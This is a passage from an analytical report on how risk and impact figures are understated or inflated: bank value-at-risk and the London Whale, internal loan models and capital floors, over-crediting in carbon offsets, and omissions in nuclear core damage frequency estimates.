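In calm periods many banks overstated their VaR. If daily results followed a bell curve, 0.09 exceptions a quarter would imply a VaR almost 30% too high. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found more extreme overstatement at the six largest Canadian commercial banks. The banks had two exceptions over 7,354 trading days, whereas an accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 74.

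A bank that overstates its VaR has to hold more capital, so overstatement is hard to explain if banks always choose the lowest permitted figure. Pérignon and colleagues suggest that the banks were very cautious and allowed too little for diversification, the tendency of losses in one business to coincide with gains in another. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks also leave a margin to stay out of the yellow zone. Using a long price history that includes an old crisis would also raise VaR.

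Banks that are short of capital could still shop for a model that reports less risk. Caution in good years may make this easier later, because a bank whose model is too conservative has a defensible reason to replace it. JPMorgan Chase made that argument in 2012, after one of its offices broke its risk limit.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In early 2012 the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value, and its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of the London staff the "London Whale". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

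In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit, and its trading pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit, which senior managers temporarily raised to $140 million. At the end of the month, with the office still in breach, the bank approved a new VaR model for it. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. These limits were the bank's own and not part of the Basel capital rule, but both used VaR to make traders reduce or justify their positions.

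Staff had begun work on the new model before the breach because they thought the old one overstated the risk. That would be a reason to correct the model, but they pressed for quick approval while the office was over its limit, and the bank did not test the replacement properly. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that employees had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. This error probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered VaR. It could have been accidental and still gone unnoticed, because a team that wants a lower risk figure has little reason to look hard for mistakes that reduce it.

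Other risk measures showed signs of trouble. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels, across several measures, between January and April 2012. In February, one of those measures, which estimated severe losses over a year, put the possible loss at $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was very close to the eventual loss. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had received notice of the breaches and the new model but did not follow up at the time.

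JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May and returned to the old one, which roughly doubled the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter. The Senate investigators also found that traders had hidden losses by valuing positions at favorable prices, which is closer to false reporting than to choosing a model that reports less risk.

The case shows in detail how a bank can replace an inconvenient number. But it is a single case, which investigators examined because the losses were enormous, so it doesn't show how often banks change models for this reason. The new model removed one of the constraints that might have stopped the trades from growing, but it did not cause them.

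### German loans

Banks' lending models can be tested in a way that trading models can't, because a bank also sets a price for each loan. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, and lower estimates led to lower capital requirements. Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its internal models and others under standard rules.

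*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used this gradual change to compare the two groups of loans. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the internal models required less capital than loans under the standard rules, even though they had higher default and loss rates.

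The banks also charged higher interest on those riskier loans. If their staff had believed the low estimates they gave the regulator, they should have had little reason to charge more, so the higher rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. Interest rates can differ for other reasons, such as a bank's market power over a borrower, but the higher rates are still better evidence of knowledge than a wrong forecast alone. The published study also found more under-reporting at banks that gained more from it.

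### Remedies and their costs

#### Expected shortfall

Regulators have tried to make the metric itself harder to exploit by replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. A bank can't lower this average by moving losses further into the tail, as it could with VaR. If losses follow a bell curve, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 of a 99% VaR, so the change matters mainly for portfolios with rare but very large losses.

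Banks that use expected shortfall can still choose which data to use. Only about six days of a 250-day year fall in the worst 2.5%, and Mariathasan and colleagues point out that expected shortfall is more sensitive than VaR to the length of the price history. The requirement to calibrate to a period of market stress does more to limit model shopping. In the worked example, it would put the one-day figure at about $70 million however calm the latest year had been, but the figure would then respond less to real changes in market conditions.

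#### The output floor

The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from its models. Capital rules convert a bank's exposures into risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier positions count for more, and then require capital as a percentage of that total. Under the Basel Committee's floor, the total that a bank calculates with its models can't be less than 72.5% of what standard formulas would give:

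$$\text{RWA} = \max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{models}},\; 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

Suppose the standard formulas give $100 billion. A bank whose models give $60 billion must use the floor of $72.5 billion, and it gains nothing by reducing its modelled figure further. A bank whose accurate figure is $90 billion can still get down to $72.5 billion by choosing models that report less risk. The floor also penalises a bank whose true figure is $60 billion. That bank gains nothing from making its portfolio safer unless the change also lowers the figure from the standard formulas.

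#### Standard formulas

Replacing banks' models with a standard formula prevents banks from choosing the model. But a standard formula is cruder, and a bank can respond by buying assets that are riskier than the formula assumes. The formula may also require much more capital. Three financial-industry associations, in comments quoted in FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal*, said that the proposed American rules would increase risk-weighted assets for market risk by 89% under the standard formula and by 30% under a mixture of internal models and the formula.

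The associations represent the firms that would have to hold the capital, and their figures came from a study with the eight largest American banks. The gap could come from errors in either calculation. If the formula ignores hedges (positions that offset each other's losses), an 89% increase is too much. But some of the increase could equally arise because the models now in use understate risk.

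A regulator could instead keep internal models and prescribe more of their details. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest requiring Monte Carlo simulation, for example, but warn that banks' models have been growing more alike, which makes the whole system vulnerable to whatever those models miss. Begley and colleagues propose comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter. This would separate a bank that under-reports from one hit by a general shock, but it would miss under-reporting common to all banks. They also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank under-reported, since banks gain most from under-reporting when capital is scarce.

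### The American proposal of March 2026

American regulators propose to drop internal models from most of the capital calculation but keep them for trading. According to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, the proposal covers the eight banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, plus others with at least $700 billion in assets or very large cross-border business. These banks now calculate their capital requirements under two systems and must meet whichever requirement is stricter. One of the systems uses internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures).

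OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), the agency's summary of the proposal, describes a single system in its place. The proposal would drop the model-based approaches to credit and operational risk. Capital for credit risk would instead depend on standard factors such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, and capital for operational risk on the volume of a bank's business. For market risk, banks could still use revised internal models, with a standard formula as a fallback. The market-risk rules would also apply to smaller banks with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, or with trading above 10% of total assets.

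Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a move from firm-wide standards for banks' market-risk models to rules for individual trading desks. The models would face closer control than they do now, and a bank would find it harder to hide a model that performs badly on one desk behind good results elsewhere.

But the proposal leaves out the output floor for market risk. The OCC's summary lists no floor among the main changes, and both Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* report that the 72.5% floor would not apply. Since banks would no longer use internal models for credit and operational risk, a floor would have had much effect only on market risk. Mondaq adds that other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules.

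The regulators had political reasons to be cautious about raising capital requirements. A 2023 proposal would have raised them substantially but failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Only one governor voted against the 2026 version. Debevoise (2026) describes it as a more measured approach that starts from the existing standard formulas and adopts Basel's changes only where the agencies think they improve the requirements.

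At the start of December 2026, the agencies had not yet held a final vote on the proposal. Public comments closed on 18 June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule*. If the agencies adopt the proposal unchanged, large American banks will lose the discretion over loan models that let German banks report less risk. They will keep discretion over trading models. Regulators will supervise each trading desk more closely but will not set a floor on the models' results.

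## Inflating the baseline in carbon offsets

The more forest loss a developer predicts would occur without the project, the more credits the project earns. Nobody can observe this baseline, so the developer faces no test like the one for banks, which eventually have too many exceptions if they understate their value-at-risk.

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares of forest holding 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and the forest shrinks by 0.5% a year, losing 500 hectares, or 200,000 tonnes. If the developer claims that 2% a year would have disappeared without the project, the baseline is 800,000 tonnes and the project earns 600,000 credits a year (ignoring leakage). If the true figure was 0.7%, the baseline should have been 280,000 tonnes and the project should have earned 80,000 credits. The claimed baseline is about 2.9 times the correct one, but the project gets 7.5 times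 as many credits as it should.

With $\hat{b}$ for the claimed baseline rate, $b$ for the true one and $a$ for the actual loss, the over-crediting ratio is:

$$\frac{\hat{b} - a}{b - a}$$

The ratio divides by what the project really achieved, so it is highest for projects that achieve little. With a true baseline of 0.55%, the same claim produces 30 times as many credits as it should. Small differences in the baseline also have a large effect on evaluators' estimates. In this example, an evaluator who puts the true baseline at 0.6% will report 15-fold over-crediting, and one who puts it at 0.8% will report five-fold. Anyone estimating the risk that an AI model adds to what existing tools allow would have the same difficulty.

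### Choosing the comparison

Most of the research concerns REDD+ projects (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation), which sell credits for protecting tropical forest. Under the first generation of rules, a developer chose a reference area outside the project, measured how fast its forest had shrunk in the past, and used a model to predict how much forest the project area would lose without protection.

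A reference area near a road or a town will usually lose forest faster than a remote project area would have without the project. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, mapped the reference areas of 17 projects certified under Verra's methods. One project in Peru used land right next to its boundary, but that land took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for the project area. It was also 78% forested at the start, while the project area was 95% forested. The other projects showed the same tendency, and 82% of the 17 had reference areas that included places easier to reach than anywhere in the project. Three of Verra's four methods required the two areas to face similar pressures, within a tolerance of 10% or 20%, and the fourth had no such requirement.

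The choice of period and model can matter as much as the choice of place. Suppose a reference area's yearly loss fell steadily over ten years, from 1.9% to 1.0%. The ten-year average is 1.45%, the average of the last three years is 1.1%, and continuing the trend gives 0.9% for the next year. In the example above, these three baselines would yield 380,000, 240,000 and 160,000 credits. All three use the same accurate data, and a developer could make some case for each.

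Developers could also set baselines with simulations, which seem to have predicted very little. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones et al., 2025) cites a check of nine projects' models against past deforestation. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the best model scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. Auditors, whom the developers paid, still accepted many baselines set this way.

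The Suruí project in Brazil showed that a better baseline was possible. It built its model with the Indigenous people who lived there and validated it properly. Of 12 project baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, its was the only one whose trend agreed with a later independent estimate. The project still failed, because illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved into the territory.

Developers have discretion over the other terms in the calculation too. Probst and colleagues describe a study of 12 forest projects whose estimates of carbon per hectare were 23% to 30% above values in the scientific literature. West and colleagues report that 75 projects deducted an average of about 7% for leakage. A review of the forest sector found average leakage of 39.6%. The estimates in that review ranged from −10% to 100%, so the right deduction for any one project is very uncertain, but an average of 7% looks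 too low.

### Projects that would have happened anyway

Researchers can judge whether a wind farm was additional by looking at what other investors built without credits. One study reviewed by Probst and colleagues examined 1,350 wind farms in India, 472 of which had received credits under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). It looked for uncredited farms on sites that were less windy and further from the grid than those of credited farms. If a worse site was worth developing without credits, the better one probably was too. The study found such a match for around half of the credited farms.

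Another study found no significant evidence that 1,494 credited wind projects in China were less profitable than uncredited ones. Wind farms need a lot of money up front and earn most of their income from selling electricity, so a small, unpredictable income from credits is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds one.

Under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme for projects in countries with their own emissions targets, a host country had to give up one of its national emission allowances for every credit it issued. If it issued credits for reductions that hadn't happened, it would have to cut its own emissions further to meet its target, unless it had allowances to spare. Several countries did, because their targets were well above what they were going to emit anyway, so they had little reason to reject projects with inflated baselines. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) found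 in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about 95% of the credits came from countries with a significant surplus. They judged about three-quarters of all the credits unlikely to represent additional reductions, and estimated that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

### Accurate averages and adverse selection

A regulator can stop developers from setting their own baselines by using a regional average, but the owners who benefit most from the average are then the most likely to join, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half the forest owners in a region have 80 tonnes of carbon per hectare and half have 120, and the regulator gives credits for carbon above the average of 100. Owners with 120 tonnes can join and collect 20 credits per hectare without changing anything. An owner with 80 tonnes who is willing to log less and build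 up to 100 would earn no credits, so they stay out. None of the credits represents extra carbon, even though every report is true and the average is correct.

A stricter baseline doesn't fix this. If the regulator raises it to 110, the owners with 120 tonnes still get 10 credits per hectare for doing nothing, and the others have even less reason to join.

California's forest offset programme seems to have worked much like this. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the programme's climate benefits fell far short of its claims. A later study of 90 projects under the Californian rules, summarised by Probst and colleagues, found that the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades before it joined. It found no significant overall change in management over the first five years. Timber investment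 companies logged their land less than before, but other owners logged more.

It is hard to call an owner who joins on the published terms a cheat. A developer who searches a region for dense forests to enrol is closer to gaming, but the credits from both look the same.

### Making more gas in order to destroy it

The HFC-23 case is different because plants had a reason to produce more of the harmful substance itself. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, which manufacturers use in air conditioning, refrigeration and plastics. Under the CDM, a plant earned 11,700 credits for every tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed, because the rules treated a tonne of the gas as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destruction cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for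 more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM had issued.

Plants can reduce the waste gas by running the process more carefully. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that waste can exceed 4% of output, but that American operators had got it down to between 1.5% and 3%. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with 3% waste destroys 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and could earn about 3.5 million credits. Cutting waste to 1.5% would halve those credits and, at €10 a credit, reduce the plant's revenue by about €17.5 million a year.

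The CDM's rules limited how much HFC-23 a plant could claim credits for. If this waste gas came only from ordinary HCFC-22 production, a plant should have produced it at about the same rate whether or not it could claim. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim. Total HCFC-22 production also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. This is better evidence of gaming than a high baseline would be, because the plants' behaviour changed with the payment.

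Russian plants did something similar under Joint Implementation with HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. According to Probst and colleagues, waste generation at the SF6 projects reached as much as 85 times the standard international values. Lambert Schneider, who studied the Russian plants with Anja Kollmuss, told Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* that such projects are especially vulnerable because each tonne destroyed earns thousands of credits.

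#### Would a correct baseline have been enough?

According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the CDM's board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010, after a campaign group requested a revision and a UN panel confirmed major loopholes. The board later adopted a stricter method, but most plants never used it, because demand for the credits had disappeared.

Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that the incentive would survive even if the board knew the true baseline. Suppose a plant would be unprofitable without credits, and would emit 100 units if it vented its waste gas but 1 unit if it destroyed the gas. The board would prefer that the plant not be built, and might announce that it won't pay. But once the plant exists, the board has to choose between 100 units of emissions and 1, so it pays. The developer expects this and builds the plant. Repeating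 the game doesn't help, because developers do best by always building.

The argument leaves out what buyers do with the credits. If they use the 99 credits to emit 99 units more than they otherwise could, total emissions are 100 whether or not the board issues them. The board therefore has a reason to abandon its threat only if it ignores the buyers' emissions or expects many credits to go unused. Paying plants directly from an international fund, which Schneider proposed and Calel supports as a fallback, would remove this problem, since nobody could use the payment to justify other emissions.

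The total damage from HFC-23 is disputed. Munnings and colleagues modelled 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that conservative CDM rules had also denied credits for many real reductions. They think the missing credits probably nearly equalled the excess ones, which would mean the projects had little net effect on emissions. Their estimate depends on a model of what the plants would have produced without the CDM and assumes they would not otherwise have installed the destruction equipment. Even if the estimate is right, some plants still responded to the incentive.

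### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues made the broadest attempt to add up the damage. They found 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared credited projects with a credible alternative, and calculated what share of the credits represented real reductions:

| Project type | Share of credits judged real | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | The same plants when extra gas earned no credits |
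| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Similar forest outside the projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Earlier waste levels and international standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Households without the stoves, and published research |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Wind farms without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | None detected | Similar forest outside the projects |

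About 16% of 972 million credits represented real emission reductions, and the other 812 million probably didn't. HFC-23 destruction had the highest share of real credits, although it is the most notorious case of gaming. The lowest shares were in wind power and American forestry, where a project owner could report every measurement truthfully and still receive worthless credits. The amount of deliberate gaming is therefore a poor guide to how much the credits overstate emission reductions.

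The figures are less certain than they look in the table. Where studies found no statistically significant effect, the calculation used zero, although the studies could have missed a small real effect. But the calculation also leaves out some causes of over-crediting, including fires that later release the stored carbon. The HFC-23 and SF6 figures come from only a few plants. The studies cover only about a fifth of all credits issued, and the rest may be better or worse.

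Two later studies looked only at forests. One of them, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared 52 REDD+ projects in 12 countries with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of unprotected sites chosen to resemble each project. Only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets. The study found evidence to support 13.2% of "tradable credits", which is not the same as 13.2% of all credits issued. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works, reports that about 35 million of the 228 million credits issued by the 48 projects with public data were real, which is about 15%.

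Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 26.5, so the decimal place means very little. The ratio falls to about 4 without the nine projects that issued the most credits.

These studies all found large over-crediting, but their results aren't independent. The studies cover many of the same projects, some share authors, and the Swinfield synthesis includes estimates from Tang and colleagues.

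#### Tracing the excess

Swinfield and colleagues looked for the source of the excess by replacing one part of the calculation at a time for the 17 projects with mapped reference areas. The projects had claimed to prevent a median loss of 0.95% of their forest a year, while the independent estimate was 0.18%. Using the projects' own measurements of forest loss inside their boundaries raised the independent estimate to 0.20%. Using their reference areas as well raised it to 0.64%, and this second increase accounts for 57% of the gap between the claimed figure and the original independent estimate.

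The reference areas and the forecasting models both seem to contribute to the gap, but the exact split is uncertain. The projects' own maps tended to detect less deforestation than the independent ones, and correcting for this in the reference areas brought the estimate back down to 0.35%. The models then account for 78% of the gap, compared with about 40% without the correction. The researchers had to infer the correction from what the maps had shown inside the projects, because the project documents didn't report deforestation in the reference areas.

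This pattern suggests gaming but doesn't prove it. Over-crediting was statistically significant for 32 of the 42 projects with enough estimates to test, whereas honest errors unrelated to the developers' interests should have been more evenly split between over-crediting and under-crediting. Other permitted methods or settings would often have given more credible figures, and earlier research had found that projects tended to choose methods that produced more credits. But conservation projects also tend to be in remote places that few people want to clear, and a developer who applied a poor standard method there in good faith would also have received too many credits.

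### The industry's replies

Most of the projects appear to have protected some forest, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they claimed too much. In the Swinfield synthesis, 36 of the 44 projects had less deforestation than their comparison areas, but the reduction was statistically clear for only 12. A few projects, including two in Madagascar, claimed less than they achieved. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

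Industry critics also object that the global forest maps used by independent researchers miss deforestation that a project's own maps would catch. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of data inside 36 projects, and the global map showed more deforestation, with a median loss of 0.26% a year against 0.17% in the projects' reports. The difference disappeared under a narrower definition of deforestation.

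Companies that verify credits have raised the more serious objection that the evaluations miss local threats such as insecure land rights. If developers chose forests because of such threats, a comparison forest that looks similar on a map may have been safer all along, and the evaluation would understate what the project achieved.

In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain why projects claimed more avoided deforestation than the researchers estimated. The 23 projects they studied had together claimed 3.9 times the estimated amount, though five had claimed less than their estimated effect. The strongest measured factor was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town or city. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility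 could explain the excess at only five of the 18 projects that had over-claimed, leaving 13 unexplained. A factor twice as strong would leave eight, and one three times as strong would leave six.

The objection is therefore unlikely to work as a general defence, since nobody has identified a factor of that size. But it could still be correct for particular projects, and a developer with good evidence of a local threat might legitimately dispute its score.

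Evaluators disagree about individual projects. Probst and colleagues compared two research groups' assessments of the same 26 projects and found that one group judged 10.5% of the credits real and the other 18.5%. The correlation between their project-level results was only 0.4. Both groups found severe over-crediting overall, but a regulator who used either group's estimates to set one project's credits could easily be wrong.

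### Reforming the baseline

Verra and the Gold Standard, another private standard-setter, responded to criticism of carbon credits for wind power by excluding wind projects in most countries. This addresses additionality without having to guess an investor's intentions, but it also excludes the occasional wind farm that needs the money. A newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts wind projects, so developers may be able to choose the more favourable standard as well as the more favourable method.

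The Gold Standard has a method for cookstoves that meters fuel or stove use directly. Other methods rely on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. The metered method had the lowest risk of over-crediting in Probst and colleagues' review.

Forest projects need a larger change because nobody can measure deforestation that didn't happen. Under two newer sets of rules, Verra's VM0048 and ART TREES, developers no longer choose the reference area. Independent data providers, who gain nothing from issuing more credits, calculate the average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement.

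But the baseline is still a forecast. In jurisdictions without such programmes, actual deforestation has differed from forecasts of this kind by as much as 100%. These errors would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random. If governments join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, they will earn credits for the fall, much as Californian owners earned credits for trees they already had. Under VM0048, a spatial model allocates a share of the jurisdiction's predicted loss to each project, which brings back some of the old forecasting problem.

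The stronger remedy is ex post certification, in which the certifier waits and then compares the project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. If a new road or a fall in beef prices changes deforestation across the region, it affects the comparison forest too. Developers wouldn't have to wait longer for their credits, because current rules already require them to measure what happened inside the project before they receive any. But they could no longer predict how many credits they would get, which would make it harder to raise money.

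Someone would still have to choose the comparison method. West and colleagues warn that no single ex post method is definitive, and a developer who could pick among several would again have a reason to pick the one that yields the most credits. A certifier could fix the method in advance and issue credits only for the low end of the estimate. In the opening example, if the true baseline could be from 0.6% to 0.8%, the project would get 40,000 credits. This would protect the buyer, but it could give a good project only a third of the credits it earned.

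Credits based on a more accurate baseline would also cost more. If the project in the example costs $800,000 a year to run, it breaks even at $1.33 a credit when it sells 600,000 credits, but at $10 when it sells 80,000. Buyers who wanted offsets because they were cheap might not pay that.

By April 2026 the first-generation forest methods had largely been phased out, but the University of Cambridge reported major delays in implementing their replacements. The market had shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion. Standard-setters had begun to adopt after-the-fact comparisons for tree planting and improved forest management, but not yet for avoided deforestation.

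## Leaving hazards out of nuclear risk assessments

A reactor's core damage frequency (CDF) is calculated from a list of possible accidents, and any accident missing from the list counts as zero. An omission can only lower the CDF, whereas errors in the other inputs can also raise it. An owner who wants a low figure therefore benefits from a short list. Accidents can also be left out innocently, because the standard method is narrow or nobody has thought of them.

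### How the calculation works

For each initiating event, such as a broken pipe, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that follows the accident forward and splits wherever a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. Every path ends in a safe shutdown or core damage. To find the probability at each split, analysts draw a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

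Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water once every ten years. Two backup pumps are then meant to start, and either can cool the core alone. If both fail, the operators can still cool the core another way, but they fail one time in ten. The core is damaged only if the supply stops, both pumps fail and the operators fail.

The fault tree gives the chance that the pumps fail. A pump is useless if it doesn't start (4 times in 1,000), if its valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or if it is out for maintenance (3 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds the three probabilities and gets about 1 in 100. Both pumps have to fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent. The whole path then contributes $0.1 \times 0.0001 \times 0.1$, or $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year.

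Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a faulty batch of bearings or a flooded room. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With $q$ for the chance that one pump fails and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the chance of losing both is:

$$P = \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2 = 0.0005 + 0.00009 \approx 0.0006$$

This is about six times the figure for independent failures, and the path now contributes nearly $6 \times 10^{-6}$. If the shared causes disable all three pumps, adding a third identical pump cuts the chance of total failure by only about 15%, whereas assuming independence would make it look like a hundredfold improvement.

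Analysts have known about common-cause failures at least since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and they include them in their models. But they have to estimate the shared fraction of failures from little data, and the result depends heavily on it. If the fraction is 10% instead of 1%, the chance of losing both pumps is more than five times as high.

The physicist M. V. Ramana, in an article reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), cites the risk assessment for the EPR, a French reactor design. It estimated that a total loss of outside power would lead to core damage once in 12 million years per reactor. Ramana attributes this very low figure to an assumption that the other failures needed for core damage would occur more or less independently of the power loss. A flood or an earthquake could cause the power loss and the other failures together.

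### Assumptions that lower the result

In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) compared the assumptions behind American assessments with operating records. The review dealt mainly with assessments that plant owners had sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the early 1990s. Lochbaum was an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety.

These assessments assumed that plants had no design errors, but owners reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, nearly one a day. At a public meeting in 1999, the Commission's head of research conceded that risk assessments didn't deal with design failures and called this a recognised weakness. Many of the reported errors may have been trivial, so the count doesn't show how much risk they added.

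Most assessments also assumed that equipment fails at a constant rate regardless of age. They ruled out failure of the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, although the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts closed in 1992 after its vessel had become brittle.

Some of the assumptions about workers were hard to defend. A study of the spent-fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania assumed that workers would start restoring cooling when the water reached 125°F. Two engineers pointed out that the plant had no instruments to measure that temperature. The Commission, the regulator that had ordered the study, kept the assumption, which Lochbaum estimates lowered the calculated probability at least tenfold.

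Owners' risk assessments also relied on equipment that might not work. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to stop the nuclear reaction. Susquehanna's owner calculated that its system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If all 35 such reactors in the country had that failure rate, routine testing should have found one failure every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum quickly found three in reports from 1996 to 1998, including one at Susquehanna and one at a plant where the system had been out of action for at least 13 years. Applying one owner's figure to every plant is a little unfair, but three failures in two years are very hard to reconcile with it.

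#### Missing hazards

Many assessments covered only accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report by the Commission's staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Around 1990, a French study found that core damage could in some conditions be as likely at low power or during shutdown as at full power.

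The scope of assessments widened slowly. In 2014 the National Research Council found that only a few American plants had assessments that included external floods or the risks during shutdown. Core damage frequency also excludes spent-fuel pools by definition, because that fuel is no longer in the core. An assessment that treats each reactor separately can miss an accident that affects several reactors at one site.

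#### Errors in the other direction

Some assumptions were pessimistic. In early assessments, experts had to guess how often initiating events would occur, and Siu and colleagues report that these guesses were higher than the frequencies in later statistics. Analysts also update component failure rates with operating experience, so after some delay the calculation includes wear that has already caused failures.

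The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas have the same blueprints. Callaway's assessment ranked a pipe break that floods a room of electrical equipment as the most likely cause of core damage. Wolf Creek has the same room, but its assessment put the likelihood of core damage from such a flood ten times lower. The owners had used different methods and assumptions. The gap shows how much discretion they had, but not which estimate was closer to the truth or whether either owner chose a method to get a particular result.

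### A proof that the figure is too low

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency* that the standard calculation can never overstate the true frequency and usually understates it. They want regulators to replace the calculation with prescriptive rules.

Their argument concerns timing. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of initiating events and $u$ the chance that the plant's protections are out of action, both of which vary over time. In their account, the standard calculation multiplies the average of one by the average of the other. The correct figure is the average of the product, which differs by a covariance:

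$$\mathrm{CDF} = \overline{\lambda u} = \bar{\lambda}\,\bar{u} + \mathrm{cov}(\lambda, u)$$

The covariance is positive if safety systems tend to be unavailable when initiating events are likely. Wortman and colleagues argue that it can't be negative, because an initiating event may break a safety system but will never repair one. The standard calculation would then leave out a positive amount, and because core damage is so rare, there are no data from which to estimate that amount.

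The equation is right, but the claim that the covariance can't be negative doesn't follow, because owners choose when to take equipment out for maintenance. Suppose storms cause initiating events at a rate of 0.15 a year in the winter half of the year and 0.05 in the summer half. The owner does all the maintenance in summer, when the protections are down 4% of the time. Over the whole year, the average rate is 0.1 and the protections are down 2% of the time, so the standard calculation gives 0.002 a year. The true figure is half of $0.05 \times 0.04$, or 0.001, so the calculation gives double the true risk. If the owner did the maintenance in winter instead, the true figure would be 0.003 and the calculation would be too low.

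The model also doesn't fit the case that seems to have inspired it. Wortman and colleagues cite Fukushima, where a tsunami destroyed generators that had been working. But their equations count core damage only if the protections were already down just before the event, which would exclude Fukushima. They also note that the standard formula can hold when initiating events break the protections, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

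Analysts estimate the chance of core damage separately for each initiating event, rather than multiplying two plant-wide averages. They can include events that disable the protections, as Callaway's analysts did with the flooded room. So the argument doesn't show that every calculated CDF is too low. It does apply where an event and a loss of protection share a cause that the analysts haven't modelled, and then there may be no data to correct the figure.

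### Fukushima

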